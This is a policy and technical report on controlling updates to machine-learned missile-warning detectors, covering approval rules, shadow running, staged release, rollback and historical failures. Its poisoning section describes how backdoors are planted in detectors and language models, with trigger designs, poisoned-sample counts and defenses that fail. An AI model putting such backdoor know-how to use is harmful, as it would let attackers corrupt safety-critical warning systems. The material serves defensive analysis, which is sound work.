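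The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* calls for a standard risk assessment before AI goes into nuclear command systems, with tests on data like those the system will receive, tests with tired or distracted operators, and simulated attacks. It would put Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office in charge of applying the framework. The memo does not mention retraining or say whether an updated model needs a new assessment, so a model could pass once and then change repeatedly without reassessment. Strategic Command would also be helping to judge systems that it operates.

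The other proposal came from a meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists a "bespoke testing, evaluation, and assurance regime" among its policy options. The regime would cover reliability, hostile interference and the performance of people working with AI, but the report's summary of the option doesn't mention updates. The report also warns against "function creep", the gradual move of AI from low-risk tasks into more sensitive ones. Some participants thought that policymakers didn't understand current models well enough to write precise rules, and that developers knew too little about nuclear operations. If so, either group would find it hard to write a retraining rule alone.

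Legislators and officials have concentrated on human control. Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". That principle protects the launch order, and retraining the detector behind the warning would not violate it, however often it happened. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials stress that people must stay in the loop, or at least supervise it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, went further in 2024 and called for research into the cascading risks and unexpected behavior that AI could bring to nuclear decisions.

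Other work weighs the benefits and dangers of using AI at all. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list greater confidence in warnings as an opportunity, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that AI could strengthen human control of the weapons in some settings. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants nuclear powers to set up crisis channels for problems with AI. Such a channel could help after a bad update, but it would not prevent one from being installed.

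### Rules that survive the objections

Some parts of the medical and aviation approaches still make sense for a learned attack-warning detector. The table separates practices that already exist elsewhere from inferences about attack warning.

| Rule | Existing basis | Inference for attack warning |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze each version and send every retrained one for full approval | Aviation's treatment of design changes | That it should apply to warning detectors |
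| Fix the passing scores before training, and record failures | Medical change plans | That the board should still approve each release |
| Approve in advance only changes with effects that engineers can calculate | None | The whole rule |
| State on the approval that results for missed detections cover launches, not attacks | None | The whole rule |
| Compare each version with last year's and with the first | Medical plans and yearly weapons tests | That both comparisons should continue every year |
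| Name the events that require a new review, such as a new sensor or a shift in scores | The gap found in Pentagon buying rules | The choice of events |
| Let a cleared team outside the operating command refuse a version | DOT&E's role, without the power to refuse | The power to refuse |
| Review a regional detector again before its output can reach strategic warning | None | The whole rule |

The last rule follows from how the 2011 instruction divides the work between regional and strategic warning. Regional commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning, because short-range missiles arrive quickly. Strategic warning has much less room for error, but it shares satellites and ground equipment with regional warning. A detector version trained on real regional attacks could therefore pass a reasonable test for regional use, then reach strategic warning through a shared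 processor with a false-alarm rate that nobody accepted for that purpose.

Requiring full approval for every retraining will be slow, and complaints about such delays led Congress to allow medical plans. Delay matters less for attack warning because, with about 200 new launches a year, a center would seldom have enough new data to justify retraining more than once or twice a year, and a board can manage that many reviews. A sudden change in an enemy's missiles is harder to handle, but engineers can add a signature or a temporary rule while the new model awaits approval. The rule about an outside team would be the most difficult to carry out, because it requires people who understand both learned models and missile warning, and the office best placed to supply them has just lost half its staff.

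## Protecting the data and updates that retrain a detector

A retrained detector can pass every test the change board sets and still contain a deliberately planted fault. An attacker can plant one by poisoning, which means corrupting the training data or labels so that the resulting detector behaves as the attacker wants. The hardest kind of poisoning to find is a backdoor, which lets the detector work normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then makes it give the answer the attacker chose. Replaying old events can expose an accidental regression, but it won't expose a backdoor unless one of those events contains the trigger.

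The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that wrote signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by the US standards institute NIST (2025). BadNets (2017) showed that adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels produced a classifier that misjudged any image with the patch. Attacks outside the laboratory have been cruder. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than a day, and at about the same time spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Other attackers submitted variants of one ransomware program to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify the whole family.

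All three operators updated their models on material that outsiders sent them. A warning center that retrains on its satellites' recordings is in a similar position, because foreign governments decide what to launch and so affect what the satellites record.

### Where corruption can enter

| Stage | What someone could alter | What could result |
|---|---|---|
| Collected data | The recordings, or the events themselves | The detector treats a kind of launch as ordinary |
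| Labels | The record of which events were launches | The detector learns to dismiss launches or to report fires |
| Simulated data | The program that generates artificial attacks | The detector recognizes only attacks that fit a false model |
| Borrowed base model | Weights that another organization trained | The detector inherits a backdoor |
| Training code | The program, its software libraries or its random choices | A backdoor appears although the data are clean |
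| Stored weights | The finished file | The center installs a detector that nobody tested |
| Delivery | The copy sent to a site | One site runs a different detector from the others |

Borrowed base models are a risk even for a center whose own recordings are secret. Engineers often start from a network that someone else trained on ordinary photographs and then adapt it. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) states that developing military detectors without such models or public data is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. Many public image collections are only lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired address controls the image there. According to NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, buying enough addresses to poison one such collection can cost as little as $60. Some backdoors survive when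 engineers retrain only a network's last few layers on clean data, so adapting the model may not remove them.

Reviewers who check every recording could still miss an attack on the training code. NIST describes one in which an attacker manipulates the random choices made during training to make the model perform worse on categories they select.

### When the adversary supplies the data

Protecting the computers isn't enough to protect the training data for attack warning, because a country that tests missiles and decoys produces some of that data without breaking into anything. The recordings are genuine, and the analysts may label them correctly.

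A country's influence on the detector depends on how engineers weight the training data. If one country made 20 of the about 200 launches among a year's 8,000 infrared events, it would supply 0.25 percent of the events but 10 percent of the launches. If engineers made launches count for half of the training to compensate for their rarity, that country would supply 5 percent of the weighted training data.

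One possible result is a gradual change in what the detector treats as normal. The closest case NIST describes involves detectors of attacks on industrial plants. Engineers often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its normal readings drift. An attacker who imitates a corrupted sensor's readings during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so that it misses the real attack. A country testing missiles could influence a missile-warning detector in the same way through its choice of tests, without tampering with any signals.

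Suppose a detector flags heat at a country's test range when the heat is more than 20 percent brighter than the previous year's average. If the country makes its tests 10 percent brighter each year, the detector never flags them, and after eight years the brightness it accepts has more than doubled. A detector that kept comparing the tests with the original average would have flagged them in the second year.

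Engineers should investigate both slow and abrupt changes in warning data. The NSA guidance treats slow changes as probable drift and abrupt ones as probable attacks, since attackers usually want quick results. That rule would fail here because a government preparing for a possible war can take years to carry out an attack on the data, and an abrupt change may only mean that a new satellite has begun operating.

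An adversary could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that suppresses an alarm. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the research literature that need control of both the training data and the data the detector receives in use. This requirement normally makes them difficult. In attack warning, however, the country that launches the test missiles would also launch the real ones, so it has some control of both. It usually can't change the labels, so a backdoor is harder to plant and generally takes more poisoned examples.

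The detector could also come to depend on a feature the adversary can remove, even if nobody intended this. If every test of a new missile shares a feature that wartime missiles lack, the detector may learn to look for that feature. Inspecting the data can't reliably show whether someone planted the feature or it arose by accident. Researchers have shown that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.

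Poisoning can also cause false alarms. *ODPure* (2026) separates "object disappearance", in which a detector misses something real, from "object generation", in which it reports something that isn't there. A general rise in false alarms would show up in a center's ordinary statistics, but false alarms from a trigger would appear only when the adversary chose, perhaps during a crisis. After several, officers might start to discount the detector. A single backdoor can also cause missed, false and mislabeled detections across a whole scene. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) found that none of the existing defenses it tested worked well against such backdoors.

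### How few poisoned examples are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few at every size, but 250 were enough, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

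A language model is very different from a missile detector, so the figure of 250 doesn't carry over. But the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, which is still a reason not to rely on a large archive for protection. The NSA guidance suggests adding clean data, including altered copies of existing examples, to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned ones, but Souly's results cast doubt on this. Copying is also risky when launches are scarce, because engineers who copy every launch recording ten times will also copy any poisoned one ten times.

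Two studies are closer to missile warning in different ways. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024) attacked detectors that find cars and people in thermal infrared images. They added a warm or cool block to cars in some training images and changed the labels so that the detector would mistake a car with such a block for a person. Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO used 1,456 ordinary photographs of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars. They added a patterned patch to some photographs and relabeled the vehicles in them as trucks.

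| Share of training images poisoned | Attack success, thermal images | Attack success, military vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | Not tested |
| 2% | 85% | Not tested |
| 5% | 92.5% | Not tested |
| 20% | 98% | 5–10% |
| 30% | Not tested | 17–39% |
| 40% | Not tested | 35–52% |

The design of the attack probably matters more than the number of poisoned images, which doesn't explain the difference. One percent of the thermal collection is at most about 135 images, yet it did far more damage than 20 percent of the vehicle collection, which is up to about 290. The thermal attack put its trigger on the car itself and changed only the labels of cars. In the vehicle study, so many wrong labels also made the detector less accurate on vehicles without a patch. In the most successful attack, its score on clean images (which combines missed and false detections) fell from 94 to 72, a drop that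 any competent test would have exposed.

Yin and colleagues also tested real triggers outdoors, using a heated signboard that cost less than $5. Cars near it disappeared from the detector's output about 96 percent of the time when the board was hot, but 9 percent of the time when it was cool. Testers who tried the right object at the wrong temperature would therefore have seen little effect. These tests favored the attack because the training and test images came from the same few places.

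The infrared study is the closer match to a missile detector, since both detect heat. But its camera recorded nearby cars in detail, while a warning satellite detects a distant hot spot, and a signboard would be invisible from orbit. A trigger for a satellite would have to be part of the heat pattern. *CIS-BA* (2025) shows that a trigger can be an arrangement of ordinary things rather than an artificial patch. Its trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, and the attack's success leveled off once more than 0.9 percent of the training data contained it. That result comes from a single test video.

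An attacker who controls the training process is more dangerous than one who controls only some of the data. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) compared the two on everyday photographs. Earlier methods that altered only the training images hid 29 to 98 percent of objects, depending on the method and the detector. When the researchers also altered the training objective, they hid 97 to 98 percent of objects from all three detectors. Accuracy on clean images fell by only about one point in two detectors and by six in the third. The success rate was lower with physical triggers on real traffic signs, at roughly 60 to 85 percent.

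This seems to conflict with the infrared study, where altering data alone worked well. One likely reason is that Yin and colleagues attacked only cars, while Dunnett and colleagues tried to hide every kind of object. A missile detector also looks mainly for one kind of object, so it is safer to plan for the infrared result. The experiment on the training process resembles what a corrupt insider or contractor could do at a warning center, and that risk doesn't depend on what the images show.

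### Defenses and what they miss

Removing a backdoor after training is hard. When Yin and colleagues deleted parts of the network, the attack's success fell to 63 percent, but the detector's score for recognizing cars also fell, from 82 to 43. A well-known scanning tool found nothing suspicious. Dunnett and colleagues retrained their corrupted traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, and the trigger still hid more than 40 percent of objects in most cases. A warning center should therefore put most of its effort into protecting the pipeline.

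| Defense | What it protects | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record of each recording's source and every later edit | Collected data, labels, simulations | A genuine recording of an event that an adversary staged |
| Approval by two people | Labels, code, release | Collusion, or an error in evidence that both rely on |
| Signed files | Data, stored weights, delivery | A file that was already corrupt when someone signed it |
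| Isolated training machines | Training code, stored weights | Corrupt material that staff bring in, or an insider |
| Repeatable builds | Training code, stored weights | Corruption in the data or base model that both builds use |
| Independently held test data | The finished detector | A trigger that the test data don't contain |
| Second detector trained separately | The final decision to warn | Poison in any data that both detectors use |

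The NSA guidance recommends keeping a signed, append-only ledger and having each person sign the revisions they make. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, engineers should abandon the run and audit the whole database. A center can go further and require a second signature from someone who doesn't work for the first signer. For labels, the second signer should look at evidence from a different sensor, because two people reading the same summary will probably make the same mistake.

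A warning center has an advantage over companies that train on web data, because 8,000 events a year is only about 22 a day. Analysts could check all of them, and certainly all 200 launches. Checking every event would be a strong defense against the simple attacks in the infrared and vehicle studies, which depended on false labels. It would be much weaker if the labels were right and the alteration were too subtle to see. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people who had learned what triggers typically look like tried to find the one poisoned image in each group of five, and they did no better than guessing. Those images were training data made by a generative model, so the result is also a reason not to approve simulated attacks just because they look right.

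Software can find some alterations that people overlook. Liezenga's AutoDetect compresses and reconstructs each image, then looks for the area with the worst reconstruction, since an odd patch is harder to reconstruct than ordinary scenery. Given one poisoned and one clean photograph from the vehicle collection, it ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94 percent of the time. But those patches were visible squares, and a staged launch would contain no patch. A filter that discards unusual recordings could also do harm by removing the recording of a new missile's first test.

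For a repeatable build, two teams train the detector from the same records on separate machines. If the software fixes the order of every calculation, their weights files should match exactly, and a mismatch means the training runs differed in some way. Without a fixed order, rounding makes the files differ anyway, and the teams can only compare scores on recordings, which won't reveal a backdoor if no recording contains the trigger. Someone outside both teams should choose the random seed so that no trainer can try many seeds and keep a convenient one.

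The second detector should use different data as far as possible. NIST describes defenses that extend this idea by splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each, and taking a majority vote. Each poisoned example can then corrupt only one model. Suppose that ten of eleven models correctly report a launch. Four poisoned examples can change at most four votes, which leaves a majority of six, but a fifth could suppress the warning. The guarantee is small, and it requires training each model on only about 18 of a year's 200 launches.

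Engineers could instead put all of one country's launches into the same part of the training data, so that the country could influence only one model however many missiles it tested. But the other ten models would then not be trained on that country's missiles, which may be the ones the center most needs to detect. An adversary will have some influence over any model trained on its tests.

A fixed rule outside the learned detector can limit the damage from manipulated training data. Engineers could make the system raise an alarm for any source above a certain brightness that moves and accelerates like a long-range missile, regardless of the learned score. A missile has to burn a great deal of fuel to cross an ocean, and a country can't remove that heat by choosing its tests carefully. Training data could not change the rule, but the rule would miss fainter launches and add some false alarms.

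Much of this is ordinary computer security. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends matching each data component of an AI system to existing security practices and then looking for gaps. A DoD guide lists security priorities for cybersecurity staff and data scientists. For attack warning, the main gap is the staged event, which signatures and access controls don't address. Intelligence analysts who know what a country might want to hide should therefore check each year's new launches for staged events before engineers train the detector on that data.

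### The case for never retraining

A center could avoid most of these risks by freezing one detector permanently. The Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal attackers all relied on models that kept updating, and an adversary's new launches can't change a frozen model. The argument is strong for attack warning, where a successful backdoor might become apparent only once.

Freezing a detector doesn't remove an existing backdoor or stop someone from swapping the weights file. Retraining on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training a corrupted language model on clean text, the trigger slowly became less effective. An adversary also has years to design missiles that a frozen detector will miss.

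The choice between freezing a detector and retraining it depends partly on how fast the frozen detector loses accuracy. Suppose it detects 95 percent of old missiles and 60 percent of new ones, and after five years half of an enemy's missiles are new. It then detects about 78 percent overall. A detector retrained every year detects 95 percent of both kinds, unless one of the five retrainings introduced an undetected backdoor, in which case we assume it detects none. On average, the retrained detector detects more missiles if the chance of an undetected backdoor is below about 4 percent per retraining.

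Nobody knows that chance, and the average overstates the case for retraining, because a detector that misses a fifth of the missiles in a large attack will probably still give a warning, while one with a backdoor may give none. But if an enemy attacked only with new missiles that resemble one another, the frozen detector might miss them all.

A center can run a retrained detector alongside a frozen older one. If the retrained detector can add alarms but not cancel the frozen one's, a backdoor in the new version can't suppress the older version's alarms. Running both will produce extra false alarms, including any that a backdoor trigger causes. This is still better than never retraining, but it works only while the frozen detector receives data it can use. When the satellites that supply that data are retired, engineers will have to either convert the new sensors' readings into a form the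 frozen detector can process or choose a later version to freeze. If they freeze a later version, they should examine its training data more closely than any other version's.

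## Putting a change into service and withdrawing it

Once the board approves a change, engineers may install it, but no test reproduces everything the live system will receive. Engineers can limit the harm from a bad version by first running it where nobody acts on its output, then giving it authority in stages, while keeping the old version ready to restore. Before that, someone has to decide that the system is finished enough to install, and the US has a poor record on that decision.

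### Accepting unfinished systems

In 1978 GAO recommended replacing NORAD's main computer systems and upgrading the faulty power supply behind the critical ones. According to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), the Air Force took no effective action and "accepted the deficient system" (427M) in September 1979. Two months later, test data leaked onto its live displays. GAO blamed the leak on faulty procedures, so accepting 427M didn't directly cause it, but acceptance meant that NORAD had to finish the system while relying on it.

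Some of the deficiencies lasted for years. GAO testified in 1985 that in the late 1970s a loss of commercial power usually shut down the warning computers for five or six minutes, until a second source came on. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reported that the main command center would not have an uninterruptible power supply until November 1985. It also reported that the software was difficult to change because the system didn't keep its functions separate.

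The Air Force then bought a replacement for 427M's communications computers, where the false alarms of June 1980 began. It had spent about $72 million on the first unit, Block I, by the time of GAO's *Attack Warning* (1988). Faults in the unit's software, restart procedure and wiring made it unusable at Cheyenne Mountain. The Air Force planned to accept it anyway and let the contractor correct it during the next phase at no extra cost. GAO recommended refusing Block I until the contractor had corrected it and tested it from end to end, but the Air Force accepted the hardware.

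GAO's *Attack Warning* (July 1989) covered all five programs to modernize the warning system's computers and communications. After almost eight years, no phase of any program was operational, and GAO described a pattern of deferring problems instead of solving them. In a follow-up that September, GAO counted 29 unresolved critical deficiencies across the five programs. The communications hardware still failed to meet 12 specifications, and the Air Force didn't plan to test it formally until July 1990.

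Free repairs were a reasonable argument for accepting Block I, and since nobody could install it, accepting it put money at risk more than it did attack warning. Accepting 427M was worse because NORAD used it to watch for missiles. A change board can separate the decision to accept a system from the decision to put it into service. It can let the buyer take delivery but keep the system out of service until the contractor has fixed a written list of faults.

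The most recent public audit of US missile-warning ground systems appears to be GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). It examines the Space Development Agency, a Space Force organization building low-orbit satellites and their ground systems. The agency plans to award contracts for a new batch of satellites every two years and replace each batch about five years after launch. A news report, *GAO flags risks in Space Development Agency's missile-tracking satellite program*, says the auditors found that the contract for the ground segment, which processes and distributes tracking data, underestimated the work. The agency had also judged technology ready because commercial versions existed, although many needed significant modification. GAO recorded that the Defense Department agreed with five of its recommendations and partly agreed with another.

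These findings are about a program still under construction, so they don't show how well the installed ground software works. But new satellites every two years will mean frequent changes to that software, and the agency will be under pressure to accept whatever version is ready because satellites will already be in orbit.

### How long to run in parallel

Shadow running means feeding live data to a new version without letting its output reach the people who act on warnings. It exposes the new version to things that replay can miss, such as late data, heavy processing loads and the sensors' current condition. The new version stays connected to the live system, so reviewers should check its outgoing connections as carefully as they would for a test.

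The right length depends on what engineers hope to find. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one event of a given kind, they have to wait about three times the average interval between such events, by the arithmetic behind the rule of three. Two weeks is enough for trouble that occurs every few days, and three months for trouble that occurs monthly. Three months would include only about 50 launches at the rate Borja reports. A retrained infrared detector should ideally run for a full year, because sun angles and weather change with the seasons.

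A year is too long to wait if the installed version has a dangerous weakness. In that case, the center could release the new version after three months, allowed only to add alarms, and continue the comparison. The board should set the comparison's minimum length in advance, in both launches and days, so that engineers can't stop as soon as the results look good. If they change the new version during the comparison, the count of launches and days should start again.

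### NET-VISA, a comparison that took years

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna has published unusually full results of a parallel run. It operates a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions, and its software has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. Global Association, in continuous use since 2001, does this by searching a grid of possible locations. NET-VISA, a statistical model that grew out of a 2009 workshop, looks for the set of events that best explains all the signals, allowing for how often each station misses real events and reports false ones.

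Staff first ran NET-VISA on a full year of recorded data, from 2013. For three days of data, analysts then examined the 116 events that NET-VISA had found and the existing process had missed, and judged 42 to be real. In July 2017 NET-VISA began running on live data, with two analysts using its results experimentally. Since January 2018 all analysts have seen its additional events, but only after reviewing Global Association's list, so NET-VISA can add events for them to check but cannot remove any.

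The table compares both programs with the analysts' final list from July 2018 to July 2019.

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the final list that the program found | 69.8% | 86.4% |
| Share of the program's events that were not on the final list | 55.9% | 52.5% |

NET-VISA missed fewer than half as many events as the other program. A slightly smaller share of its events went unconfirmed, but its list was about 16 percent longer, so it had somewhat more unconfirmed events in total. Analysts built the final list partly from the two programs' output, so it isn't an independent standard. But in the 2013 replay, NET-VISA also did better on events that seismologists had confirmed separately.

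NET-VISA learns where earthquakes usually happen, so it might dismiss an explosion in a quiet area. Its developers checked this with North Korea's 2013 nuclear test. The unusual location lowered the event's score by only 12.7, leaving a total of 821.5. This result is less reassuring for a faint explosion than for one that many stations detect. In a 2021 trial of the full processing chain, NET-VISA performed better than Global Association, but some of the events it created didn't meet the organization's own definition of an event. Enforcing that definition reduced its performance by 5 percent.

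NET-VISA was also retrained weekly, recalculating much of its model from the previous 60 days of analysts' results. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, describe work to fit the model to five to ten years of data and then leave it unchanged for a year or longer, so that its results are more consistent. That would bring it much closer to a frozen model. They also write that the center adds NET-VISA's events to its standard lists, which suggests that the program still supplements Global Association. The automatic lists remain incomplete, and Ali, Alamneh and Rambolamanana (2025), in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, found that searching for missed events still significantly improves the final lists.

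The CTBTO could take this long because analysts review the events by hand, starting from a list that is ready six hours after the data arrive. Officers at a warning center have only minutes, so they need to know beforehand what to do if two versions disagree.

### When versions disagree during a possible attack

During shadow running, only the approved version should be able to raise an alarm. This rule is hard to apply when the new version reports a launch and the approved one does not. If engineers pass the report on, they in effect let an unapproved version raise an alarm, but if they keep quiet, they may be withholding the first sign of an attack.

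One compromise is to send such reports to a single duty officer, who asks the crew to look at the raw sensor data. The crew can call a conference if those data justify one, but not on the new version's report alone. This is practical if the new version produces a few extra reports a month. If it produces thirty a day, the crew will soon ignore them, so engineers should measure the rate before setting up the arrangement.

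After release, the center may keep both the old and new versions live for a while. A launch report from either should be enough to convene a display conference, and it should not be cancelled because the other version reports nothing. Agreement between them is weak confirmation, because both process the same sensor data.

Nobody should switch versions in the middle of a possible attack to settle a disagreement. A restart could lose the tracks of missiles already in flight, and engineers are unlikely to have time to find out which version is right. An exception is a version that has stopped working or is reporting missiles that no sensor has detected, as NORAD's communications equipment did in June 1980.

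### Releasing in stages

Software companies usually install a new version on a few machines before sending it to the rest. CrowdStrike, which sells software that watches computers for intruders, did this for its code but not for its detection data. On July 19, 2024, a data update crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

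CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the cause. The company's software compares activity on a computer with patterns that the company sends out. One type of pattern had 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every pattern of that type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The July update contained a pattern that required a specific value there. An automatic checker passed it because the checker was designed for 21 values. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing value.

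CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on its code, including its machine-learning models, then released it to its own staff, to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection patterns skipped these stages because they counted as configuration data. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied instead on its automatic checker, a stress test in March and the success of four earlier patterns.

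CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The withdrawal protected machines that hadn't received the update but didn't repair those that had already crashed. It took until July 29 for about 99 percent of the company's Windows installations to come back online. The company now releases detection patterns in stages too, waits between stages to collect data, and lets customers decide when to install them.

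The plain classification file that the Missile Defense Agency wants for its radars would need similar protection. A new entry in a data file can make unchanged code do something it has never done before, so engineers should run the complete system with each new entry.

A warning center can stage a release by changing one sensor or one computer at a time. GAO noted that the communications part of 427M had two computers, one processing live data and the other running as a backup. With such a pair, engineers can install the new version on the backup, switch live processing to it, and leave the old version on the other machine. Releasing to one command post at a time would be a mistake, because officers conferring about the same event might see different numbers. The center can also expand the new version's authority in stages, for example by letting it trigger display conferences for six months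 before it can contribute to an alert of bomber crews.

Before the first stage, engineers should brief every shift on the events for which the versions gave different results during shadow running and explain how to tell which version is live.

Someone on each shift should have the authority to withdraw the new version without asking the board. The center should name that person in the installation order and choose someone who isn't responsible for the project's schedule. Putting the version back into service should require the board's approval. This makes withdrawal easier than installation, which is sensible as long as the old version still works.

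### The Patriot correction that arrived too late

On February 25, 1991, a Patriot air defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The Army had finished a software correction nine days earlier. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the computer's clock.

The clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as 1/3 does in decimal. The computer kept only 24 bits, which made its value for 0.1 too small by one part in 2^20, or about one in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the calculated time was therefore behind by

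360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 = 0.343 seconds

This error alone should have been harmless, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and both times would be behind by almost the same amount. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* explains that the errors didn't cancel because an earlier update had introduced a more accurate way of converting the time, but programmers hadn't inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it.

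| Conversion used | Second pulse | First pulse | Calculated interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method for both | 360,000.657 | 359,999.657 | 1.000 seconds |
| New method for the second pulse only | 360,001.000 | 359,999.657 | 1.343 seconds |

The computer used the interval to predict where the Scud would be next. GAO calculated that the area it searched was off by 55 meters after 8 hours of running, 137 meters after 20 hours and 687 meters after 100 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

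On February 11, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the search area shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Patriot would lose a Scud at a shift of 50 percent. Since the shift grew steadily, it would reach that level after about 20 hours, but the office didn't make that calculation. Officials assumed that American crews didn't run the system for so long. They released corrected software on February 16, and on February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

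The software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on Army documents, reports that the tape arrived in Saudi Arabia on February 24. Both dates could be right if the tape took two more days to reach the base. Installing the software would also have required shutting down the battery for one or two hours.

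Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The Army could have told crews to do this every eight hours as soon as it had confirmed the Israeli result, without waiting for new software. When engineers find a fault in a warning system, they should immediately send crews any temporary measure that works and state the limit in numbers. Regular restarts might not have saved the soldiers, because Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

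The Army gave the correction little priority because it had seen no related tracking failures, but it also had few ways to detect them. US commanders had decided not to attach external data recorders, fearing that these might shut the system down. The Israelis used the recorders, and their data revealed the fault.

### Why going back is hard

Rollback means returning a system to its previous approved version. It requires a copy of the old program, inputs that the program can process, and recipients who can use its output. If the center has replaced a satellite since the update, the old detector may have no calibration table for the new satellite.

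Changes to message formats cause similar trouble. Suppose an update adds a confidence score to each warning message, and the command posts install software that expects it. After a rollback, the old version sends messages without the score, and the command posts may reject them or misread another field. CrowdStrike's crash came from a mismatch of one field. Engineers can avoid this problem by updating the command posts' software to accept both formats before they change the sender. They then remove support for the old format only when nobody expects to need a rollback.

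An update that combines several changes is also harder to reverse. The Patriot's more accurate clock conversion came with modifications for fast ballistic missiles. Restoring the earlier software would have let the clock errors cancel again, but it would probably have made the Patriot worse at tracking Scuds. Releasing changes separately takes more time but lets engineers withdraw one without losing the others.

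After several months with a new version, crews have learned its mistakes and may have forgotten the old version's, so they need another briefing when the old version is restored. Restoring it also brings back its known weakness, and crews may again need the temporary rule or extra analyst that compensated for it.

Engineers should rehearse and time the rollback on a separate test system before installation. They should repeat the rehearsal whenever a sensor or message format changes. If the old version no longer works, the board should know that the change cannot be withdrawn and decide whether to adapt the old version or prepare a different fallback.

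### When to withdraw a change

The board should choose the signs that call for withdrawal before installation, when nobody yet has a reason to explain them away.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| An attack warning that no sensor data support | Withdraw as soon as officers have dismissed the warning |
| A confirmed launch that the old version detects and the new one misses | Withdraw, or let the old version add its alarms |
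| Crashes, restarts or late output | Withdraw if the old version doesn't have the same trouble |
| Many more conferences than before | Withdraw if the number passes a limit set in advance |
| More disagreements with the old version than in shadow running | Stop further stages and investigate |
| Installed files that don't match the approved ones | Move live warning to a verified computer |

Past records can help set the limits. In 1979 NORAD held 78 display conferences for possible threats, or 1.5 a week. If they occurred at random at that rate, six or more would fall in one week only about once in four years. A limit of six a week would therefore seldom cause a needless withdrawal, but it would be too high to reveal a small increase. To detect one, engineers would have to compare several months of records.

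Most of these signs reveal false alarms or equipment trouble. A version that has become worse at detecting an attack may give no sign, because there is no attack for it to miss. The altitude alarm at Guam was ineffective for two and a half years before the crash, but it seemed to have improved because it produced fewer nuisance alarms.

The board should therefore review each change on a fixed date, even if nobody has complained. CTBTO similarly reviews a monitoring station's certification after any change that significantly affects detection or data quality, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists ten stations and one separate gas-detection system that passed such a review that year. For a warning detector, engineers could review the first three months and then each full year. They would run all new confirmed launches, and the withheld older ones, through offline copies of the new version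 and the one it replaced. The board should consider withdrawing the new version if it misses launches that the old one detects, even if the year has been quiet.
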